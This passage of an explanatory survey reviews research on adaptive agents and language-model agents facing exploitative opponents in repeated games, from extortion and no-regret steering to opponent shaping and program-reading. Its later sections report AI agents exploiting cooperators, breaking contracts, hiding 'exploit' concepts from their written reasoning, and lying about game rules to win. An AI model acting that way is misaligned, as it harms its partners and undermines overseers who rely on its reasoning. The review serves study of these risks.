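For example, suppose the agent uses its past scores to assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three opponent strategies. It predicts that an opponent reasoning about it would choose the third. With c = 0.6, the combined probabilities are 0.2, 0.12 and 0.68, so the agent mainly prepares for the third strategy. If the opponent is not reasoning at all, these predictions fail, c falls, and the agent relies on past scores again.

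Yang and colleagues tested the agent in a small soccer game on a 7-by-7 grid, with six possible strategies for the opponent. They compared it with an agent that uses only Bayes' rule and with two earlier methods based on neural networks. The win rates were:

| Opponent | Bayes' rule only | DRON | Deep BPR+ | Bayes-ToMoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches among fixed strategies | 99.4% | 76.5% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
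| Uses Bayes' rule to predict the agent | 49.8% | 74.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
| Alternates between these two behaviours | 66.3% | 75.4% | 78.9% | 98.5% |

Two agents that use only Bayes' rule each win about half the time against each other. Bayes-ToMoP almost always beats such an agent because it reasons one step further. It does slightly worse against simple opponents because it takes longer to recognize that they are not reasoning about it.

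Bayes-ToMoP loses this advantage against an opponent that reasons equally far, such as a copy of itself, and an opponent that reasons one step further could presumably beat it. It also handles only two players, and the tests used competitive games, where an agent can infer its opponent's score from its own. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a good score for one player may be good or bad for the other.

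The opponents in the table only used strategies on the agent's list. To handle strategies that aren't on the list, Bayes-ToMoP checks its recent win rate. If the rate is below a threshold, the agent treats the opponent's strategy as new and learns a reply from scratch. In tests, it found a good reply to a new strategy, but only on the assumption that the opponent would not change strategy while the agent learned.

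### Opponents that switch too quickly

An adaptive agent is always replying to the recent past. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors needs three rounds to recognise a change in its opponent's strategy, and until then it keeps playing its old reply. Its opponent plays rock for several rounds, and the agent learns to play paper. The opponent then switches to scissors, and when the agent has learned to play rock, to paper, and so on. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the agent's results depend on how long the opponent waits between switches:

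| Rounds between switches | Rounds the agent wins | Rounds the agent loses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that chose at random would average 0 in every row, so adapting helps only if the opponent keeps the same strategy for more than twice as long as the agent takes to identify it. Against an opponent that switches every three rounds, the agent identifies each strategy correctly but still loses every time.

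Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in their video games, where detection became less accurate as the opponent switched more often. In Fruit Gathering they set α to 0.02, so even with perfect readings the estimate would need about 34 steps to move halfway to a new value. If an opponent switched between full defection and full cooperation every 20 steps, the estimate would end up moving between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent would always treat the opponent as moderately cooperative. With a larger α, the estimate would follow the switches more closely, but the agent would also react to errors in the readings.

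Using a longer record has the same drawback. Yang and colleagues note that a longer record makes their test for new strategies more accurate but slower. Adapting better doesn't remove this trade-off, but an agent can stop adapting when its replies keep failing and return to a strategy that is safe against any other agent.

### Choosing among expert strategies

An agent can choose a strategy by checking which of its own strategies are earning enough, without identifying its opponent. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compares S++, an algorithm based on this idea, with 24 others. S++ starts with a set of "experts", each a complete strategy for the game. With some experts, the agent tries to teach the other player to accept a fair split. With others, it demands the larger share or learns the best reply to whatever the other player does.

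In the 2017 preprint, *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall and colleagues give the rule for choosing among them. S++ has an aspiration level, the average payoff it thinks it can achieve, and it considers only experts that could potentially earn at least that much. It follows one of them for m rounds, earns an average of R, and then updates its aspiration level A:

new A = λᵐ × old A + (1 − λᵐ) × R,

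where λ is between 0 and 1 and determines how slowly the level changes. Suppose that λᵐ is 0.9 and S++ starts a prisoner's dilemma with an aspiration level of 4. A cooperative expert can earn only 3, so S++ tries one that demands more. The opponent retaliates, and both players get 1. The aspiration level falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97, and at that point S++ can consider cooperating. An opponent that gave in would have kept the aspiration level high, and S++ would have gone on exploiting it.

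The comparison covered a wide range of two-player games with two moves each. Crandall and colleagues ranked the 25 algorithms by six measures, including average payoff and worst result, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. This gave each algorithm 18 ranks:

| Algorithm | Average rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 2 |
| Manipulator | 3.7 | 8 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 20 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 15.3 | 23 |
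| Exp3, which minimises external regret | 17.2 | 25 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 17.6 | 25 |
| Random choice | 24.4 | 25 |

Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift do well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in other games, and they don't adapt to their partner in long matches. S++ ranked first or second on every measure.

S++ was less successful with people. When it played four games with human partners, both sides cooperated in less than 30% of rounds. People did no better with each other. Crandall and colleagues then built a version called S#, which can send and respond to simple messages, such as proposals and threats. Messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people played with S# or with each other. According to the preprint, two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, largely because people sometimes broke their promises or defected after cooperation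 had begun.

S++ cooperates with copies of itself, but it learned to bully a weaker learning algorithm, so an operator should not assume that it will play fairly. Partners that adapt to a stubborn exploiter can also end up rewarding it. For example, S++ gave in to Bully because accepting the smaller share was its best reply. In games of 50,000 rounds, Bully tied with S++ for the highest average payoff.

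### Steering an agent that learns

Many learning algorithms guarantee low external regret, meaning that over a long match they do about as well as the best single action would have done against the same opposing moves. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much a player can gain from knowing that its opponent learns this way.

The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random mixture of moves, when the other player then chooses its best reply. Deng and colleagues prove that a player can earn an average arbitrarily close to this value against any learner with vanishing external regret, as long as each of the learner's actions is useful in some situation. The player repeats the strategy it would commit to, adjusted slightly to make the desired reply strictly best, and waits for the learner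 to find that reply.

A player can sometimes do much better by changing its strategy partway through. The following game is a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with a small payoff set at 0.1. In each cell, the steering player's payoff comes first and the learner's second:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steering player wants the combination of Bottom and Right, which gives it a payoff of 2. But if it commits to Bottom, the learner prefers Middle. The steering player's best commitment is to play each row half the time, which makes Right a best reply and gives the steering player an average payoff of 0, the game's Stackelberg value.

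Now suppose that they play 1,000 rounds and the learner always chooses the action with the best total so far. The steering player does this:

1. It plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner plays Left and collects 50 points. Its records show that Middle would have earned −500 and Right would have earned 0.
2. It switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 point a round, so after 50 rounds its total has fallen to 0, level with Right.
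3. It continues with Bottom for the last 450 rounds. The learner plays Right, because Middle is still recovering from its total of −500 and reaches 0 only at the very end.

The steering player earns 2 points in each of the last 450 rounds, which brings its average over the whole match to 0.9 points per round instead of 0. The learner finishes with 0 points, the same as it would have earned by always playing Middle or always Right. Its external regret is therefore zero, so checking its regret would not reveal a problem.

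The strategy works because the learner weighs old rounds as heavily as new ones. Deng and colleagues call such learners mean-based, a class that includes common algorithms such as multiplicative weights and Exp3.

#### What low swap regret guarantees

Swap regret, a stricter measure, reveals the mistake. For each action, it compares what the learner earned in the rounds where it chose that action with what another action would have earned in the same rounds. In the example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds, all against Bottom. Middle would have earned 1 more point in each of those rounds, so the learner's swap regret is 450.

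Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, an opponent's total payoff over T rounds is at most VT plus an amount that grows more slowly than T, where V is the Stackelberg value of one round. Low external regret gives the same guarantee if the learner has only two actions, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is necessary in general, because for any algorithm without it, there is a game in which an opponent can gain substantially more than the Stackelberg value.

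The guarantee limits the opponent's payoff but does not ensure that the learner gets a fair share. The learner is safe from being steered into mistakes, but a bully can still exploit it. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. A driver can get its Stackelberg value of 5 by always going straight, because a learner with low swap regret will learn to swerve and get 1.

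A learner with low external regret is protected from extortion in the prisoner's dilemma, but only because it defects. The learner and the extortioner then each get about 1 point a round, and the learner also misses out on cooperation with partners such as tit-for-tat.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that low swap regret may also take a very long time to remove the opponent's advantage, and that games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions. An opponent must discover its best commitment before using it, and low swap regret can make this much easier. In a game from *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the number of rounds needed grows polynomially with the number of actions against a learner with low swap regret, but exponentially against a mean-based learner.

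#### Giving one's own agent false information

Someone who uses a learning agent can steer other agents by lying to their own. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, give the example of two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. Each unit costs 1/2 to make, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. Each firm tells its agent what production costs, and the agents then learn to maximise profit:

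| Costs the firms report | Quantity each produces | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 reports 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

When firm 1 understates its costs, its agent produces too much, and firm 2's agent learns to produce less. Firm 1's profit rises by 12.5%, while firm 2's falls by about 44%. If both firms lie as much as is worthwhile, each earns 28% less profit than if both had been honest, although their customers pay less.

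An investigator who examined only firm 1's agent would find an ordinary learning algorithm working correctly. The exploitation comes from the information the firm gave it, so an audit has to check the agent's inputs and objective as well as its behaviour.

### Exploiting mistakes without taking risks

When an agent departs from a safe strategy to exploit an opponent's weakness, it usually exposes a weakness of its own. The opponent may even fake a weakness and then switch strategies. Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* shows how an agent can limit this danger in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent starts with a strategy that guarantees the game's value, which is the average payoff a player can secure whatever the opponent does. It then risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

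Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors with one extra option: the second player can pass, which gives the first player 1 point. The first player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing at random, so each pass is a gift of 1 point. If the agent is the first player, it keeps an account of these gifts:

1. The account starts at 0, and the agent chooses at random.
2. The opponent passes, and the account rises to 1.
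3. The agent suspects that the opponent plays rock too often. It now plays paper, which can lose at most 1 point.
4. If the opponent plays scissors, the account falls to 0, and the agent goes back to choosing at random. If the opponent plays rock, the account rises to 2, and the agent can continue.

With only half a point in the account, the agent could play paper half the time and choose at random otherwise. Its worst expected loss would then be half a point.

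The agent must use expected payoffs in this account, not its actual winnings, because an agent that chooses its moves at random can win several rounds by luck. If it risked those winnings, its average payoff could fall below its guarantee. The method therefore calculates what the agent's mixture of moves would earn on average against the move the opponent made.

This is a strong guarantee, but it can stop an agent from exploiting obvious mistakes. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an agent that chooses at random averages 0 even against an opponent that always plays rock, so the account never rises and the agent can never safely start playing paper. The method is most useful in games such as poker, where some bets lose money even against a cautious opponent. Permanent defence was costly for the poker programs that Mazrooei and colleagues tested, so an agent could benefit from being able to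 leave its safe strategy sometimes.

Applying the same rule to the prisoner's dilemma would prevent cooperation. A player can guarantee itself 1 point a round by defecting, but risks getting 0 by cooperating first. With nothing in its account, it must defect. Two players following this rule would defect forever, although they could have earned 3 points a round if each had risked 1 point. An agent that wants to cooperate therefore needs a small starting budget to risk on the first move.

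### Making extortion unprofitable

An extortioner keeps its strategy fixed and relies on its victim to adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse the roles: they fix the victim's strategy and let the extortioner adapt. They call a strategy "unbending" if it has two effects on any extortioner:

- The extortioner's payoff falls whenever it raises its extortion factor, so it does best by bringing the factor down to 1, an equal split.
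- The scale φ of the extortioner's strategy makes no difference. Against other opponents, φ leaves the ratio of the surpluses unchanged but can affect how much both players earn, which would give the extortioner another way to raise its payoff.

One large group of unbending strategies is related to extortion itself. A generous player can use its own moves to ensure that it always falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by, say, twice as much as its opponent does. If x is the extortioner's average payoff and y is the generous player's, the two strategies together require that

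x − 1 = χ(y − 1) and y − 3 = 2(x − 3),

where χ is the extortion factor. Solving for x gives

x = 1 + 2χ/(2χ − 1).

This equals 3 when χ is 1 and falls towards 2 as χ rises. The extortioner still gets the larger share of the surplus, but the surplus shrinks.

Another unbending strategy is the PSO Gambler, which an optimisation algorithm found in earlier research. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never does so after exploiting its opponent. If its opponent has exploited it, it cooperates 52% of the time, and after mutual defection, 12% of the time. The table compares these strategies with a victim that always cooperates. In each cell, the extortioner's average payoff comes first and its opponent's second:

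| Extortion factor | Always cooperate | Generous strategy | PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.31, 2.54 | 2.50, 2.00 | 2.14, 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 | 1.99, 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 | 1.91, 1.30 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 | 1.84, 1.08 |

An extortioner earns more against an unconditional cooperator when it raises its extortion factor. Against the other two strategies, it earns more each time it lowers the factor, and both players approach 3 points a round as the factor approaches 1.

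#### What refusal costs

Until the extortioner changes, a player that refuses extortion scores less than it would by cooperating fully. Against an extortion factor of 2, the PSO Gambler earns 1.50 points a round, while full cooperation would earn it 2.25. If the extortioner eventually agrees to a fair split, the player earns 3 points a round. Refusing therefore loses 0.75 points a round before the change and gains 0.75 after it, so the player comes out ahead if the extortioner gives in before the match is half over. The generous strategy loses less before the change and breaks even if the extortioner gives in about 56% of the way through. Tit-for-tat refuses more harshly. Both players get only 1 point a round, so the extortioner must give in within the first 37.5% of the match for the player to at least break even.

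These calculations assume that the extortioner can learn, since refusing a fixed program only loses points. A player that doesn't know which kind it faces can refuse for a while and check whether the measured extortion factor is falling. This gives up a few points for information, as the opening move against an unknown opponent does, although short records give only rough estimates of the factor.

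The students in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues may have held out against programs that could not change because they cared about fairness. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyzes the data and points out that full cooperation was the fairest choice against a generous program but led to the most unequal outcome against an extortioner.

#### When unbending strategies fail

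An extortioner that adapts its strategy may still not learn to cooperate. In a companion paper, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu study a game in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. The opponent can adjust how often it cooperates after a cooperation and after a defection.

Suppose b is 4 and c is 1, and the unbending player's chances of cooperating are:

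- 100% after mutual cooperation;
- 75% after its opponent exploited it;
- 0% after it exploited its opponent;
- 31.25% after mutual defection.

An opponent earns 2.22 a round if it always defects and 3 if it always returns cooperation, but its payoff dips slightly before rising as it moves from the first strategy to the second. If the opponent never cooperates after a defection and initially returns cooperation less than one time in seven, small improvements therefore lead it towards permanent defection. Only an opponent that starts above that level learns to cooperate fully. Chen and Fu show that other unbending strategies do not have this problem, so the choice of strategy matters when the opponent learns in small steps.

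Whether win-stay lose-shift is unbending also depends on the game's payoffs. It is not unbending with Axelrod's payoffs, but it becomes so if one player cooperating alone produces a lower total than mutual defection. In Chen and Fu's example, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −3. An extortioner with a factor of 2 then averages −0.45 against win-stay lose-shift, which averages −0.23. The extortioner's surplus is still twice its opponent's, but both are negative, so the extortioner loses twice as much.

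Refusing to give in to extortion can be easier to sustain in a population, because unbending players also meet each other. Two PSO Gamblers earn 3 points each per round, while two extortioners earn 1 each. Chen and Fu calculate that natural selection can favour PSO Gamblers over extortioners whose extortion factor is 2 in any population of at least three players. In a population of two, the extortioner has the advantage because the two meet only each other. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that, in simulations where players interact with their neighbours, the share of PSO Gamblers stayed almost constant as extortioners became greedier, which helped cooperation survive.

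Continuing to refuse may be the hardest part. An unbending player that starts to maximise its own short-term payoff will be tempted to give in. If it does, the extortioner has no reason to change. Chen and Fu simulated matches in which both players learned, and found that the unbending player could still enforce fairness if it kept some of its original strategy. They also note that people have given up resisting when their opponents received a bonus for winning or had more power.

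## How language-model agents respond to exploitative opponents

Unlike a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat, which responds only to its opponent's last move, a language-model agent can use the rules, the history and the opponent's messages to reason about what kind of player it is facing. To protect itself, it has to recognise an exploitative opponent, choose a good reply and keep to that reply for as long as it works. Models often manage one of these steps but fail at another, so they don't reliably do better than tit-for-tat. An opponent can also lie to them in messages, which tit-for-tat ignores.

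### What a model believes about its opponent

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, measured a model's recognition of its opponent separately from its choice of reply. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, play 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five opponents with fixed strategies. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but they told the model only that there was a 70% chance of another round. They showed it the last ten rounds and asked which action best served its long-run interest, without naming the game or the opponent's strategy.

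The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut this reasoning off after every sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: what type of player is the opponent, and will you cooperate or defect? The probabilities of the answers show how the model's belief and its intended move changed as it reasoned:

| Opponent | Correctly identified before reasoning | Correctly identified after reasoning | Probability of the best move before reasoning | Probability of the best move after reasoning |
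|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model defended itself well against constant defection, but it also tended to defect whenever it was unsure. This explains why it played well against the random opponent despite rarely identifying it, since defecting is the best reply to any player that ignores what the model does. The model's score against grim trigger also overstates how well it played. Grim trigger never cooperates again after the model's first defection, so defecting becomes the best move for the rest of the game. Many of the moves scored as correct were therefore correct only because of an earlier mistake.

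Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. With a 70% chance of another round, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns an expected 10 points over the game, and always defecting earns 7.3. Even after both players have started to defect, the model would do better by returning to cooperation. It would get 0 instead of 1 in the next round, but tit-for-tat would then cooperate too, so the model's expected total, counting that round, would be 7 instead of 3.3.

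Part of the problem was that after ten rounds of mutual defection, the history in the prompt looks the same whether the opponent plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Cooperating once would have distinguished the two strategies, but the model's average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

The model also had trouble sticking with a correct identification of its opponent. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with a wrong identification, it had reached the correct one earlier in the same reasoning. In one case, it settled on tit-for-tat, then reread an old defection in the history and rejected that identification.

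### Recognising a cooperator and exploiting it

Against an opponent that always cooperated, better recognition led to more defection:

| Rounds | Average probability given to "always cooperates" | Average probability of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 65% | 60% |
| 11–20 | 98% | 92% |
| 21–30 | 100% | 98% |

In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. It finished with 136 points and its opponent with 21. If the model had kept cooperating, both would have finished with 90. In a round of another game, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply within about five sentences after it concluded that the opponent always cooperated.

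Across all five opponents, changes in the model's belief predicted later changes in its intended move better than the reverse. This supports the view that the belief shapes the decision, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test this by changing the belief directly. When the model defected against an unconditional cooperator, it was also doing what the prompt asked, since defecting is the best reply. Still, the ability to understand an opponent protects a model from defectors and also lets it exploit cooperators, so improving that ability through training would not necessarily make models safer.

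*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that steering a model towards equilibrium play makes it more exploitative in cooperative settings, and that a single agent playing this way can cause cooperation in a group to collapse.

An overseer may not find signs of exploitation in a model's written reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to search the model's activations for "exploit" and related words. In 74% of rounds, such words appeared in the activations but never in the reasoning. They were more common against the random player and the unconditional cooperator than against the constant defector. But the words alone don't show who is exploiting whom. In one round against tit-for-tat, they appeared while the model considered whether its opponent was taking advantage of it.

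Exploitation also occurs in more realistic tasks. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents, a supplier and a customer, negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several weeks without any enforcement. Agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling agents not to break contracts, or describing institutions that reward compliance, reduced this to 2.8% to 13.1%, but the agents also earned significantly less.

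### Too little retaliation, or too much

People often punish extortion, as students did when Hilbe and colleagues tested them. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gave small open models the same kind of test, with 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four programs. It measured how much more each model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones, and how far its cooperation fell after a program exploited it.

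Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating after the program had exploited them. Reasoning models tended to prioritise immediate points, which damaged cooperation with generous partners as well. A brief reminder to maximise total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models reciprocate more, so they seem to have had the ability but not used it.

Jung and colleagues call the first pattern "passive compliance" and treat it as a weakness, but it earns more than any other response against these fixed programs. The test is a better measure of how closely models resemble people than of how well they protect themselves. An agent that gives in to every extortioner would still be a tempting target for opponents that can adapt.

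Some models can punish an exploitative opponent and then forgive it. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) staged a betrayal in a game where each agent picks a number and higher numbers are greedier. In round six, the opponent chose 5.625. The agent answered with 5, slightly above the roughly 4.7 that would have earned it the most, giving up some profit to punish the opponent. When the opponent dropped to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75, the level at which both do best together. A single staged sequence shows that this behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

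An agent that remembers earlier exploitation can also become too suspicious. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different models play a ten-round public-goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Some groups first played three other games, mostly short ones in which defecting paid. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from the results, and these went into the prompts for the next. The average payoffs in the final game were:

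| Preparation | Average payoff (tokens) |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Earlier games, with strategic lessons | 153.6 |
| Earlier games, with neutral advice | 251.1 |

The strategic lessons caused the harm, since groups that played the same games but received only neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully" did best. With the strategic lessons, 62% of the reasoning that Madmoun and Lahlou examined carried over pessimism from the earlier games, compared with less than 5% with the neutral advice. One agent defected in the first round because of what had happened in a different game. An operator that lets agents keep notes on exploiters therefore needs to check that the notes don't make them hostile to innocent partners.

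Announcing cooperation can also lower payoffs. When players could send a one-word message in the same game, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to the exploitation and punishment of agents that signalled cooperation. Exploitation alone cannot explain the fall, because it only moves tokens between players, and higher contributions increase the total. Most of the loss must have come from punishment, which costs the punisher one token and the target three.

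Messages raised payoffs only when the game multiplied contributions by 4 instead of 1.6. When four players share the pot equally, a multiplier of 4 gives each player back one token for every token it contributes, so players gain nothing by free riding and there was no exploitation for the messages to overcome.

### Steering another model's training

A model that continues to learn from its games faces an additional danger, because an opponent can influence what it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested it with two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a model with 2 billion parameters. One copy was an ordinary learner and the other was the "shaper":

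1. The two play five episodes of 20 rounds each. The ordinary learner sees only the last round's moves, while the shaper also sees a running count of all outcomes since the first episode.
2. After each episode, the ordinary learner's weights change to increase its own score in that episode.
3. The shaper's weights change only after all five episodes, to increase its total over the full 100 rounds.

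The shaper can therefore learn to give up points early if this makes its opponent more exploitable later. After training, the average payoffs per round were:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

(A lone defector gets 4 points in this version of the prisoner's dilemma, instead of 5. In chicken, the two ordinary learners settled on one driver always giving way, and which one it was varied between runs.)

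The shaper left its victim worse off than extortion would have. With these payoffs, an extortion strategy can never earn more than 3.67 points a round, because its victim always gets at least 1. The shaper's victim got almost nothing, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. A learner that rarely defects gets little information about what defecting would earn, which may be why the victim kept cooperating.

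The shaper succeeded whether its opponent initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The extra information was not enough by itself to produce this result. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a running count of the outcomes in each episode, both learners still ended up with 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma.

The same method can teach an opponent to cooperate. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, the shaper led the ordinary learner to cooperate, and the learner earned 2.86 points a round instead of 1. This depended on the extra reward, because with the normal payoffs the shaper exploited the learner.

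An operator can block this kind of shaping by not training a model on its games with untrusted agents, but that may not be enough if the model also adapts within a game. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that agents trained to work out the best reply to each opponent during play became vulnerable to extortion. Two agents that had learned to extort such players pushed each other towards cooperation when they then trained against each other.

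### Training a model to reciprocate

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make language models greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families to maximise their own rewards in three two-player games, and all of them became greedier. They then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that trains an agent to help partners that have treated it well and punish those that have not.

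The method relies on a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better a move turned out than expected. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. If Aₜ is the agent's own advantage in round t and Bₜ is its partner's, the training signal is

Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …).

The sum in brackets shows how well the agent has been doing lately. The number γ makes recent rounds count more, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose that both equal 1, and that cooperating costs the agent 1 point and gives its partner 3:

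- If the earlier advantages add up to +1, the signal is −1 + 3 × 1 = 2, and training makes cooperation more likely.
- If they add up to −1, the signal is −1 + 3 × (−1) = −4, and training makes cooperation less likely.

Without the added term, the signal would be −1 in both cases and the agent would learn to defect.

Piche and colleagues estimate advantages by running several games with the same random events and comparing each result with the average of the others. The agent also trains against older versions of itself, so that it doesn't adapt only to its latest behavior. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the trained agent doesn't need them to play.

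In Trust-and-Split, the hardest of the three games, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each gets a private rock, paper or scissors card, and the agent with the winning card values each coin at 10 points, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Honest agents can give all the coins to whichever agent values them more, so each averages 50 points a round. If both always claim all ten coins, each averages 27.5.

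Piche and colleagues compared agents trained by Advantage Alignment with greedy agents, trained on their own reward, and cooperative agents, trained on the sum of both rewards:

| Pair | First agent's points per round | Second agent's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
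| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agent trained by Advantage Alignment lost little to a greedy opponent and earned much more with a copy of itself than greedy agents earned with each other. But it took advantage of cooperative agents, which earned 37.1 points with it, compared with almost 50 with one another. The method therefore protects the trained agent better than it protects that agent's partners.

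#### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to low reasoning effort. One tactic was to lie about the rules. When the smaller model held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it said that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. A similar attack worked on GPT-5 nano, although the researchers ran that test only once.

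Agents trained in the same way against the Advantage Alignment agent could not exploit it and learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that it resists exploitation by ordinary learners, but the tests did not include an opponent trained to shape what others learn.

The training is not yet dependable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, a model from a different family, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed answers. Prompting a model without this training to play like tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

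### Reading the opponent's program

Agents would need to guess less if they could read one another's strategies. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the opponent's code and then chooses the player's moves. This allows a program to limit its cooperation to programs that will cooperate in return.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand programs that play games. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered o4-mini's accuracy only to 84%, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Models were less accurate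 on programs that make random choices.

This question shows whether a program would exploit a cooperator, but not whether it can defend itself. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate get the same label because neither defects first.

In a second experiment, agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. They played ten matches, and between matches each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some were also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and others were encouraged to deceive.

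Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but did not do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the program they had just seen, so they lost only a few points to deceptive agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, one of the oldest fixed strategies.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which a type spreads if it scores above average. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mixture. In a more complex game where agents collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both types. Transparency helped limit exploitation, but it did not guarantee that the cooperative type would take over.

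### How the wording of a prompt changes the result

Most of these experiments describe the game and the agent's role in only one way. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such choices matter. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same persona, a strategic player that maximises its long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in its opponent and adapts. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98% of rounds when the persona was written as a short paragraph, and in 23% when it was written as a bulleted list with nearly the same words.

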